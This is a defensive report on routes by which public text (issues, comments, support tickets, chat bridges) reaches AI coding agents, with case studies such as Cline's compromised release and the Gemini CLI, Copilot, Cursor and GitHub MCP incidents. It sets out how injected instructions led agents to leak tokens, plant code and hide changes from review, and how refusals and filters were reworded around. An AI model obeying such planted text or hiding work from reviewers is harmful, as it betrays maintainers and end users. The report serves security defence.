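# Keeping public feedback separate from the work queues of AI coding agents

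## Public feedback, work queues and coding agents

Software projects receive a lot of text from strangers. Users report crashes, request features, comment on each other's reports and fill in support forms. Many projects now also run AI agents, programs that use a large language model to read text, choose the next step and carry it out with tools such as a command line. A triage agent labels, deduplicates or ranks incoming reports. A coding agent edits code, runs commands and proposes the changes to the project.

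In this report, a public channel is any place where outsiders can write text that reaches the project, and an agent's work queue is the set of tasks it treats as instructions. On GitHub, the code-hosting site where most of the evidence on this subject comes from, the two can easily be the same list. GitHub's *About issues* advises that teams can use issues both to collect bug reports and to plan and track their own work. Using one list for both did little harm while only people read it.

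### One bug report, handled by people

Suppose a small command-line tool for converting spreadsheets crashes on any file with an accented letter in its name. The tool's code is in a repository, which is a set of files together with the history of every change to them. A user who hits the crash reports it by opening an issue, which is a thread with a title, a description and room for comments.

A day or two later a maintainer, one of the people with the right to change the repository, reads the issue. During triage, she asks which version the user has, reproduces the crash, checks that nobody has reported it already and decides that it deserves a fix. She then adds a line telling whoever takes the job to make the program accept accented file names and to add a test. This turns the issue into a task, a step called promotion here. Projects without agents rarely name this step because it happens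 in the maintainer's head.

A volunteer takes the task. He cannot write to the repository, so he makes a fork, which GitHub's *About forks* defines as a copy he owns that stays connected to the original. He fixes the bug in his copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge his changes into the project. The maintainer reads the changes and the test results, then merges the pull request.

She first decided that the report should become work, and later decided that the code was good enough to accept.

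### The same report, with an agent reading new issues

A project usually needs some automation to start an agent. GitHub's own automation system is GitHub Actions. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs to run when some event occurs, and a runner is the server that runs them. Each run gets a fresh virtual machine on the runners that GitHub provides.

The event that starts an agent run is called its trigger, and the public can cause several kinds. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists one event for issues that somebody opens, edits, labels or assigns, and another for comments. Each of these activities starts a run unless the workflow file narrows the list. The file must already exist on the repository's default branch, so a stranger can start an existing workflow that responds to issues by filing one, but cannot add a new workflow that way.

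Now the same user files the same crash report. The event starts a runner, and the agent receives the project's instructions along with the issue's title and description. A triage agent adds a label, perhaps posts a comment, and stops. A coding agent searches the code, runs the converter, edits files and opens a pull request. The maintainer may first learn of the crash from that pull request.

This is a considerable gain for a real bug with an easy fix, and the maintainer still reviews the code before merging it. But she no longer decides whether the report should become work. The user created the task by filing the issue, and nobody judged whether the crash was real, whether the project wanted it fixed, or how to word the task.

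Her remaining decision does not make up for the loss, since it concerns only the code in the pull request and comes after the run has finished. By then the agent has already executed its commands and posted its comments, using whatever rights the project gave it. Those rights take two main forms:

- An access token is a string that lets a program act on an account or repository. As GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* explains, GitHub creates a new one, the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job. Any action in the workflow (a reusable component, such as the one that runs the agent) can reach this token even if the workflow file never passes it on, and for that reason GitHub advises projects to grant it the fewest permissions that will do.
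- Secrets are sensitive values that a project stores for its workflows, for example the password for publishing a new release. A workflow can read a secret only if its file includes it. GitHub blanks out secrets that appear in logs, but GitHub's *Secrets* warns that this is not guaranteed, because a program can transform the value into a form that the filter misses.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) divides the agents on GitHub into triage agents, coding agents, code review agents and continuous integration agents. Code review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. Continuous integration agents run inside the automatic building and testing of changes, with a shell and often with tokens and secrets. Agents in all four classes commonly hold a GitHub token, and many start on events that any account can trigger.

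*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports what GitHub's code search returned in September 2026 for the ready-made actions of three AI companies, which gives a rough measure of how common such set-ups are.

| Action | Company | Workflow files that refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Anthropic | about 30,300 |
| Codex Action | OpenAI | about 2,200 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Google | about 1,600 |

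These are counts of files, and one project may have several. Some of the files may be abandoned or may start the agent only when a maintainer asks. The search also misses agents that run without a workflow file, such as an assistant in a developer's editor that fetches issues on request. The counts show that the practice is widespread, but not how many projects let a stranger start an agent.

### Information about a problem, or a task

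A project can treat public text as information about a problem or as a task. Suppose a user ends a crash report by saying that deleting the settings folder makes the problem go away. A maintainer would read this as a clue that old settings may be involved, but an agent that treats the issue as its assignment may delete the folder.

People can easily read an issue as feedback without agreeing to act on it. A project loses that distinction when a new issue directly starts a coding agent. This can cause problems even when nobody is attacking the project. A sincere user can misdiagnose a fault or ask for a feature that the maintainers rejected last year, and the agent will start working on it.

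A project can keep public feedback separate from its agents' work queues and still respond to it through a monitored intake. This is a public channel that the project reads and answers but that cannot by itself create work for an agent. An agent may help with the reading, as long as promoting feedback to a work queue remains a separate step, taken by a person or system with the authority to do so.

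Requiring a maintainer to approve each run only partly protects a coding agent from attacks through public feedback. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval blocks an attack because the agent never starts, while granting it restores the exposure. If the agent then takes its task from a stranger's own words, the maintainer has approved the run without choosing what the task says.

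### Why the agent cannot keep the difference by itself

Developers can use the project's instructions to tell the agent to treat issue text only as information. This helps somewhat, but it is unreliable because of how language models process text.

A model receives its instructions and its material in a single stream of tokens, which are small pieces of text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes everything as "glued together" before it reaches the model, which then cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in content that the model will read while doing some other job, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) showed early on that this worked against real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines. The attackers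 didn't need direct access to the model and only had to place text where the application was likely to retrieve it. An issue tracker is well suited to this attack because the project has asked the public to write there and told its agent to read what they write.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He regards the underlying problem as the same. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be properly fixed. A programmer can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, and the database engine will never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts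 the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator, mark untrusted passages or scan for suspicious phrases, but these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

The two agree, and seem right, that a model's low failure rate is useful to someone building a system but is a weak guarantee in a channel where an attacker can reword a failed attempt and file it again. Isbarov and colleagues write that the most advanced models increasingly resist instructions planted in issues and pull request descriptions, although their tests still found at least one serious attack that worked against every provider. Willison notes that a product that catches 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security.

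The maintainer also can't count on spotting the planted text. GitHub lets anyone write an HTML comment, a passage between special marks that, as GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* explains, does not appear on the displayed page. Most agents receive the raw text, including these hidden passages. Nakibly and Babo found a case from July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The visible part of the issue was an ordinary report about a crash at startup. A hidden comment contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy the workflow's access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might reveal it.

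### The confused deputy

Planted instructions would matter much less if the agent had no more rights than the person who wrote them. When someone without a program's privileges tricks it into using them, security engineers call the program a confused deputy.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells the original story, which he calls nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

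The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its operators and its user, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing records without already having it.

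A triage or coding agent is in much the same position, because it uses a token supplied by the project and reads issue text written by a stranger. Nakibly and Babo contrast this with a README, the introductory file that a project's maintainers write and visitors' agents read. An attack in a README needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users, whereas anyone can write the issues and pull requests that the maintainers' agents read.

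Hardy's solution only partly applies to language models. Programmers could rewrite the compiler to state whose authority it was using for each request to open a file. But a model generates each command from all the text in its context, and neither the model nor an observer can reliably tell whether the command came from the project's instructions or from the issue. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the model can do, and he repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Someone who files an issue on a public project can generally do little besides post text, so under this rule an agent reading the issue should not have a token that can change the code.

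### The lethal trifecta

Willison considers an agent dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. His example is a flaw in GitHub's official connector for AI assistants. The connector could read public issues, which an attacker might have filed. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests, so it combined all three.

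An agent that starts on new issues easily meets the test. The issue is untrusted content, the token or a stored secret is private data, and a public comment is a way to send that data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, so the test is a quick, useful check on a proposed design.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, however, and Isbarov and colleagues apply it too broadly when they call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks in general. The consequences they list include an agent approving a malicious pull request and an agent inserting a backdoor into the project's build configuration, and neither requires the agent to send private data anywhere. A coding agent with no access to secrets can therefore still do the wrong work on a stranger's instructions.

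Applying the test to one workflow at a time can also mislead. The coding tool Cline ran a triage agent in a workflow that had no access to the secrets for publishing releases. Willison (2026) recounts that an attack route starting from an issue title still led to those secrets, and that an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline.

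## What happened when an issue tracker fed an agent directly

Cline is open-source software that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added the triage workflow, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each new issue and wrote a first response. The unauthorised release of the command-line program came eight weeks later. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, gives his account in *Clinejection* (2026), and Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) is Cline's own account.

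### From an issue title to the release credentials

The triage workflow ran whenever anybody opened an issue. Anthropic's action normally runs only for accounts with write access to the repository, but Cline had set `allowed_non_write_users` to a wildcard that let in every GitHub account. This choice is understandable for a bot that answers the public, but it let anyone start an agent by filing an issue, with no promotion step in between.

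The workflow then inserted the issue's title into the prompt, among the maintainers' own instructions. Khan found that a title written to look like an error message could get Claude to install a package the attacker had chosen. Installing a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, can run a script that comes with it, so Claude had no opportunity to inspect the script first. Cline had failed to separate the issue text from the instructions for sorting it.

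Claude could do this only because Cline had equipped it like a coding agent, with far more tools than triage requires. It could run shell commands, write and edit files, and fetch web pages. Rizwan calls shell access in these conditions "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

The maintainers had limited the workflow's token so that it could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Khan agrees that the only secret directly exposed was the key Cline used to pay for Claude.

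But the triage workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. GitHub Actions caches files such as downloaded libraries so that later runs don't have to download them again. Any workflow on the default branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if the workflow's file never refers to caching. The nightly workflow started at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded its libraries from the cache, and had the credentials for publishing.

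GitHub doesn't allow changes to an existing cache entry, and the triage token had no right to delete one, so an attacker couldn't overwrite the stored libraries directly. But in November 2025 GitHub had begun evicting the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache passed 10 GB, instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the real libraries were evicted, then store altered ones under the same names. The next nightly run would load the attacker's code alongside the publishing credentials. Cline had withheld those credentials from the triage agent, but the agent could still affect the release build through the cache.

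Cline also told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That requirement applied to the production workflow, so anyone holding the credentials for nightly test versions could bypass it, because those credentials could also publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two registries for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be tied to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions of its command-line program.

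At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline compared it with the previous release and found the program itself byte-for-byte identical. The intruder had added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and says nobody tampered with its editor extensions.

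OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory on the release, rates it as low severity. That seems fair for what the intruder did, but the same token would have let them publish malware. Neither the advisory nor the post-mortem gives a download count. Khan cites Cline's announcement of five million installs, but that figure doesn't show how many people installed this one version of the command-line program during those eight hours.

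### The warning that nobody answered

While strangers' issues went straight to an agent, a private warning about that agent went unanswered for 39 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan files a private report through GitHub and emails Cline's security address |
| 8 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer, after another researcher raises the matter in Cline's chat |
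| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan alerts Cline |
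| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February | An outsider publishes version 2.3.0 with an old npm token |

The first suspicious failures came 30 days after Khan's report. Once Cline responded, it removed the triage workflow in half an hour, so responding at any time in the first four weeks would probably have closed the route before those failures began. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

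The repair also failed, because Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked their work on a page that lists an organisation's npm tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token didn't appear there. Cline therefore responded to a specific warning that someone held live credentials with an assurance that it believed but that was false.

### How the intruder got in

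Khan tested the opening step in a mirror of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key and a small change to the logging. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in the planted title every time. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's workflow files, GitHub's documented behaviour and his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere. Rizwan confirms the triage settings, the shared cache and the exposure of the publishing credentials. He says an attacker could have followed the full route.

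Neither Khan nor Rizwan establishes that the intruder got in through the triage workflow. Khan considers it the most obvious way in but says the first step remains unclear, and Rizwan doesn't identify an issue that started the attack. Khan did find good evidence that somebody had altered the cache. A cleanup step in the failed nightly runs had produced no output, which he recognises as a trace of Cacheract, a cache-attack tool he had published.

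The inference still looks sound. Khan notes that before agents, an attacker would usually have needed to get in through a code contribution or a maintainer's account, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised commits. It is less certain that the same person altered the cache, wrote the anonymous email and published version 2.3.0, since Khan only presumes that the publisher was whoever had exploited the flaw earlier.

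### The same design in other projects

Cline adopted this design in December 2025, the same month that the security company Aikido described it publicly. In Aikido's *PromptPwnd*, Daelman reported that many workflows put outsiders' text into a prompt while giving the agent powerful tokens and the tools to use them. These workflows used Gemini CLI, the Claude Code and Codex actions, or GitHub AI Inference, a service for calling a model from a workflow.

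The risk varied among these products. The Claude and Codex actions accept only users with write access unless a project removes the restriction, and a Codex workflow is vulnerable only if the project has also weakened a second safety setting. GitHub AI Inference becomes dangerous when a project connects it to GitHub's tools. But once a project had opened the Claude action to everyone, Aikido could almost always leak a privileged token. This worked even when the workflow kept the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched the text itself, so leaving the title out of the prompt would not have made Cline safe.

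Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, claims that the problem affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. It names none of them, and Daelman writes that only some of the workflows are confirmed to be exploitable. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* adds that some projects reserved major tasks for trusted maintainers, while others let outsiders start the agent by filing an issue. We therefore can't tell from Aikido's figure how many of the companies were open to attack by outsiders.

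An attacker can exploit this design without stealing a token. Microsoft (2026) describes an issue on a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where an agent tried to resolve every new issue by searching and reading the files, then opening a pull request. The attacker disguised the issue as a request for "diagnostic telemetry". The agent found the right page, added invisible HTML that would have stolen visitors' session tokens, and proposed the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test payloads.

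That agent used its tools exactly as the project intended, but nobody had decided that the project wanted telemetry. This is the clearest case of public feedback becoming work without anyone choosing it.

### Google's triage agent, repaired three times

Researchers repeatedly found ways to attack the issue triage workflow in Google's own Gemini CLI repository, which shows how hard it is to repair such a workflow piece by piece. In the version Aikido examined, the agent held a GitHub token and could edit issues. Aikido copied the setup to a private fork with test credentials, and a planted instruction led the model to write those credentials into the issue. Google fixed this within four days.

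By April 2026 the triage workflow was vulnerable again. In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) describes testing the same template on another Google repository, where the live agent posted its Gemini key and cloud credentials in a public issue. He blanked the issue and reported it. His company, Pillar Security, found the template in at least eight Google repositories besides Gemini CLI's.

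The Gemini CLI workflow removed the GitHub token from the agent's environment as a precaution, with a comment explaining why. But an earlier step had saved the same token to disk, where the agent could read it. The token could not change code, but it could start other workflows, including one that could write to the repository and would run code from a branch the attacker chose. Like Cline's cache, the token connected a restricted triage job to a more powerful one.

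The workflow also had a list of permitted tools, but Gemini CLI ignored the list in the mode that approves every action automatically, which the workflow used. Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the day after the report, and a week later released a version that enforced the list.

In June, Lisichkin discovered that the new version had not protected these workflows. Lisichkin (2026) explained in *A WIF Of Fresh Access* that August that the workflows still gave the list under an old setting name, which Gemini CLI no longer read. The program found no list, so it allowed everything.

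Before noticing this, he had tried to make the agent read out a cloud credential using only the tools on the list. The model reproduced about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long before going wrong. But the misnamed setting had left the agent with unrestricted shell access, so it could send the whole file. Google's setup script had given the credential's account the right to impersonate any other account in its Google Cloud project, so the credential could be used to gain editing rights over the project.

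Lisichkin ran both full attack chains on copies of the workflows and relaxed the system prompt so that the model would cooperate. His tests therefore show what an attacker could reach after a successful injection, but not how often an injection would succeed against Google's actual prompt. The leak from the live repository shows that at least one injection did succeed against that prompt.

### Ways past an access check

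Cline had let anyone start its agent. Projects that kept the restriction to users with write access weren't necessarily safe, because the check could fail. GMO Flatt Security found that the Claude Code action's write-access check approved any GitHub App, which is a program with its own GitHub identity that anyone can register. An outsider could install an App on their own repository and use it to open an issue in someone else's. In one mode the action also checked that the user was human, but the mode projects use for automated runs lacked that check.

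The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that the agent's environment held credentials that an attacker could exchange for full write access to a repository's code, issues and workflows. Anthropic used the vulnerable workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action there, and thousands of other projects would have pulled the altered version.

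Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a subtler failure in runs started by applying a label. The action checked that the right person had triggered the run and ignored comments written after the trigger, but in version 1.0.185 these two checks referred to different events. A user with GitHub's triage role, which lets people manage issues but not change code, could therefore get text into a run with write access to the repository.

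Requiring a person to start the agent can also fail. GitHub's Copilot coding agent begins work when someone assigns it an issue. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, so that a maintainer would see a harmless request and assign it to Copilot. The maintainer chose to promote the issue, but the agent received different text from what the maintainer had approved.

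GitHub had also removed secrets from the agent's shell, scanned its commits for tokens and restricted its network access, but Guan got past all three protections. The agent could read the secrets from a neighbouring process, encode them so that the scanner missed them, and put them in a pull request, which the network rules had to allow. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code, whose shell ran in a sandbox without the secrets while its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In Microsoft's laboratory test, with the action open to users without write access, that tool could read the project's Anthropic key.

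Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same approach on other products. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed instructions in a pull request's title, and Google's Gemini CLI Action followed instructions in an issue's title and comments. Both tools could start without any action by a maintainer. Guan acknowledges a significant limit on the pull request attack. GitHub does not normally give secrets to workflows that run on pull requests from forks, so a project must have chosen a configuration that does.

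At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found them in the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in default configurations, so the problem was not limited to projects that had changed safe defaults. According to SC Media, Novee's second attack on Claude Code extracted data by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

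### Disagreements about severity

The vendors accepted most of these reports but handled them quite differently. The scores below use CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of flaws that goes up to 10.

| Reported by | Product | Severity | Vendor's main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan | Claude Code Security Review | 9.4 | Blocked one command |
| Guan | Gemini CLI Action | No score given | Added warnings to the system prompt |
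| Guan | GitHub Copilot agent | "Informative" at first | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Lisichkin, April | Gemini CLI | 10 | Enforced the list of tools |
| GMO Flatt Security | Claude Code action | 7.8 | Fixed the access check within four days |
| Microsoft | Claude Code | No score given | Blocked access to sensitive files within a week |

Anthropic rated Guan's finding critical, paid him $100 and said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." Google paid $1,337. GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, saying that the issue was known, that it posed no significant risk and that its staff could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this leak. GitHub then reopened the report, called the problem an architectural limitation and paid $500.

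Guan criticized the fixes in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. He said that Google's new warnings left the agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic had banned one command when it should have allowed only the necessary ones. He had not tried a full attack on Anthropic's repaired version, so his claim that the method still works there is a reasonable prediction. He also objected to the vendors' silence. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that none of the three had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier security tools use to flag a known flaw. Guan knew of users whose workflows were still set to use a vulnerable version.

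Google and Lisichkin also saw the cloud credential differently. Google explained that the credential gave access only to a sandbox project used for Gemini CLI's triage. Lisichkin accepted this, but pointed out that the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google recommended to its customers. A company that had followed the instructions in a project containing production systems, and let its agent read public issues, would have had the same flaw with much more at risk.

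## Finding every route from the public to the queue

Cline's maintainers deliberately opened their triage agent to every GitHub account, so they knew that strangers were writing to it. Other routes are longer, and often nobody chose them. For example, a customer emails a support address, the support desk copies the email into the developers' tracker, and a developer asks the assistant in her editor to deal with the ticket. Everyone involved did something ordinary, but the customer's email has become a task for the assistant. A project has to find these routes before it can decide where to cut them.

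### Making the inventory

It is usually easier to start from the agents, because a project has fewer agents than public channels. The repository's workflow files show which agents start automatically. Maintainers will have to ask their colleagues about the rest, since an assistant in someone's editor may leave no trace in the repository.

Many of these assistants fetch text through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other services. An MCP server is a program that lets the model use one service, for example to read issues on GitHub or query a database. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a 2025 report on an attack through support tickets, advises organisations to list all their MCP servers and check whether outside systems can feed text into the data behind each one. People are likely to skip that check because a tracker that only employees can log in to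 looks private, even if a program copies customers' messages into it.

The project should then answer five questions about each channel:

- Who can write to it? This includes anyone who can make text appear there, with or without an account.
- What copies the text elsewhere? Some messages pass through two or three systems before an agent reads them.
- Which agent reads it, and when? An agent that reads the channel only when a developer asks still counts.
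- What can that agent do? The answer should cover its tokens, its tools and every place where it can post.
- Can software still identify the original author? A name inside the text doesn't count, because anyone could have typed it.

People forget integrations they set up two years ago, so the list is worth testing. A maintainer can send a harmless message containing a made-up word through each public channel, wait a day, and search for that word in every tracker, database and agent log. If the word turns up somewhere unexpected, the list is missing a route.

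Old text belongs in the inventory too, because an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can read attacks left in them. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in their census of hidden text on GitHub. When they checked on 10 November 2026, 34 were still online with their hidden text intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed.

### An example: the spreadsheet converter

Suppose the spreadsheet converter from the earlier example now has a web version, a support address and a chat server, and its developers use an AI assistant in their editors. Its inventory might look like this.

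| Channel | Who can write | What copies the text | Agent that reads it | What the agent can do | Can software identify the author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New issues | Any GitHub account | Nothing | Triage agent, on every new issue | Add labels and post comments | Yes |
| Comments on issues | Any GitHub account | Nothing | Coding agent, when a maintainer assigns the issue | Edit code, run commands, open pull requests | Yes, if the agent receives each comment with its author |
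| Pull requests from forks | Any GitHub account | Nothing | Code review agent | Comment and approve | Yes |
| Suggestions in chat | Anyone who joins the chat server | A bot files each one as an issue | Coding agent, on every issue from the bot | Edit code, run commands, open pull requests | No, GitHub shows the bot |
| Support email | Anyone with an email address | The support desk copies it to a private tracker | Editor assistant, when a developer asks about her tickets | Anything the developer can do on her laptop | No, the tracker shows the support desk |
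| Feedback form | Any visitor to the web version | The website stores it in the customer database | Editor assistant, when a developer asks for recent feedback | Read and change the whole database | No |
| Crash reports | Anyone who copies a public key from the web page | An error-tracking service collects them | Editor assistant, when a developer asks it to fix recent errors | Anything the developer can do on her laptop | No |

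New issues, which most maintainers would probably think of first, are among the less worrying routes in this project because the triage agent can only label and comment. The chat suggestions are much more worrying because anyone who joins the server can give work to an agent that edits code, and GitHub attributes every request to the project's own bot.

The maintainers should also read the table by agent, because checking connections one at a time can miss the risk of combining them. The editor assistant appears three times, so one session could include a stranger's crash report, the customer database and everything on a developer's laptop. Each connection may have seemed reasonable on its own, but together they supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

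### How a bridge hides the author

A bridge is software that copies text from one system to another, such as from a support desk to an issue tracker. It has to post under some account, and the natural choice is one that belongs to the project. GitHub labels every issue and comment with an author association, which is the posting account's relation to the repository, such as owner, member, contributor or none. When a bridge posts, this label describes the bridge's account rather than the person who wrote the message, so a stranger's message can appear under the label of a trusted bot.

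Nakibly and Babo found a case in Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Users request features, the bot files the requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026, one of these issues contained a request for a new command. It also contained text that GitHub does not display, with requests for the agent to make the command award the requester a million points, keep the award secret during review, and disguise the requester's name in the code if necessary.

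This attack required no stolen token or technical exploit. An agent that treats a user's request as a specification would build everything in it, including the backdoor. The requester also tried in advance to defeat the owner's remaining safeguard, the review of the finished code. The census records only attempts, so we don't know whether the agent built the command.

The issue did include the requester's name, since the agent had to know who should get the points. But the name in the body was text supplied by the same stranger, so a request could have falsely named the owner as its author. An inventory should therefore give a bridge the same trust level as the least trusted person who can write to it. A project can distinguish between senders if the bridge records each one in a separate field that the sender cannot edit, but every later program then has to check that field instead of relying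 on the trust given to the bot.

Some products connect public feedback to the agents' board on purpose. AgentsRoom's *A Feedback Board for AI Agents* describes a task board that receives reports from a public page, a form embedded in a website and a browser extension. These reports sit beside tasks the developers wrote. When someone moves a report into the "In Progress" column, an agent starts work with the reporter's own words and any later conversation as its brief. AgentsRoom argues that a good bug report already contains what an agent needs, and that a team of one to five people gains nothing by rewriting it.

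That is a fair point about the effort of rewriting. AgentsRoom also requires a person to start each run, and it calls automatic execution of strangers' text a security hole. But the person who moves the card accepts whatever the stranger wrote, so Isbarov and colleagues' objection to relying on approval applies here too.

The browser extension can also bring in text from people who never contacted the project. A user selects some broken text on any web page, and the extension files a report with that text and the page's address attached. If somebody else wrote the text, their words appear in the report under the user's name. The inventory should list the writers of those pages as well as the users of the extension.

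### From a support email to a developer's laptop

The attack that Zenity Labs reported relies on two connections. Many companies connect Zendesk, a support desk, to Jira, a tracker for planning work, so that customers' tickets appear in Jira automatically. Developers connect Jira to Cursor, an AI code editor, and ask it to handle their tickets. Anyone who can email the support address can then send text to an agent on a developer's machine.

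Zenity first wrote a ticket that asked for the API keys in a repository, and Cursor refused. When Zenity called the keys by the name of a fruit instead, Cursor searched the repository, found a login token and sent it out. In another test, Zenity tried to get dummy Amazon cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. Cursor rejected several requests before it followed one that described the file as a kind of riddle. Zenity had switched on Cursor's protection for files outside the project, but Cursor could read them anyway.

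The repository theft worked only because Cursor was in auto-run mode, in which it acts without asking. Zenity turned this mode off in the cloud credentials test, so Cursor prepared to send the credentials and waited for approval. A developer who read the request carefully could have rejected it, but Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every action is exhausting. The tests also began with the Jira ticket, and Zenity did not report sending an email along the whole route. It describes linking Zendesk to Jira as common practice, which seems right.

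Cursor could send out the stolen data by requesting a web page whose address contains the data, or by posting a comment on the ticket. If the company synchronises Jira and Zendesk in both directions, the comment may go back to the customer, who in this case is the attacker. An inventory therefore needs to cover both directions of each bridge.

Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor's team called it a known issue but did not offer a fix. The team told users to connect only to servers that access trusted content, and recommended a settings file that hides sensitive files from the agent. Zenity regards that file as a best-effort control. A company that followed the advice about trusted content would have to disconnect any tracker that receives customers' tickets.

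A support ticket can also do damage without leaving the support system. The security company Cato showed this with the MCP server from Atlassian, which makes Jira. An outsider submits a ticket, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the model carries out the outsider's instructions with the employee's access. It can then put internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, calls this another case of the lethal trifecta.

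### Assistants that read on request

A project can have a route from the public to its agents even if no agent starts on public events. The GitHub flaw that Willison used to illustrate the trifecta is an example. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) considers a developer who has one public repository and several private ones, and who connects GitHub's MCP server to an assistant. An attacker files an issue in the public repository, and the attack begins only when the developer asks the assistant to look at the open issues.

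Invariant's demonstration used a public repository for a Pacman game and Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Claude read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the Pacman project. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The application requires approval of each action by default, but Invariant notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

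Invariant says GitHub could not fix this alone, because its server did exactly what the assistant asked. Invariant recommends limiting an assistant to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce this limit. The limit is a good one because it keeps the public issue and the private data out of the same session. A developer can get much the same protection from a token that covers a single repository, although Invariant finds such tokens too rigid for some work.

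GitHub has since added three protections. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server scans whatever an assistant sends to a public repository and blocks the request by default if it finds a secret. This should prevent many thefts of passwords and keys. It would probably not have stopped Invariant's attack, because a salary and a travel plan don't look like credentials.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced two more changes:

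- The server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and undisplayed parts of code blocks before the model receives an issue or pull request. GitHub turned this on for everyone. It narrows the gap between what the maintainer and the model read, but it leaves instructions in plain view untouched.
- An optional lockdown mode shows the assistant only text from people with push access, which is the right to change the repository's code. If an outsider wrote an issue, the assistant gets an error when it tries to open it. If outsiders commented on an insider's issue, the server leaves out their comments.

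GitHub recommends lockdown for workflows that could otherwise process malicious or misleading text from untrusted users. Lockdown would have blocked Invariant's attack at the start. But it also stops the assistant from reading the public's bug reports, so a maintainer cannot use it for triage.

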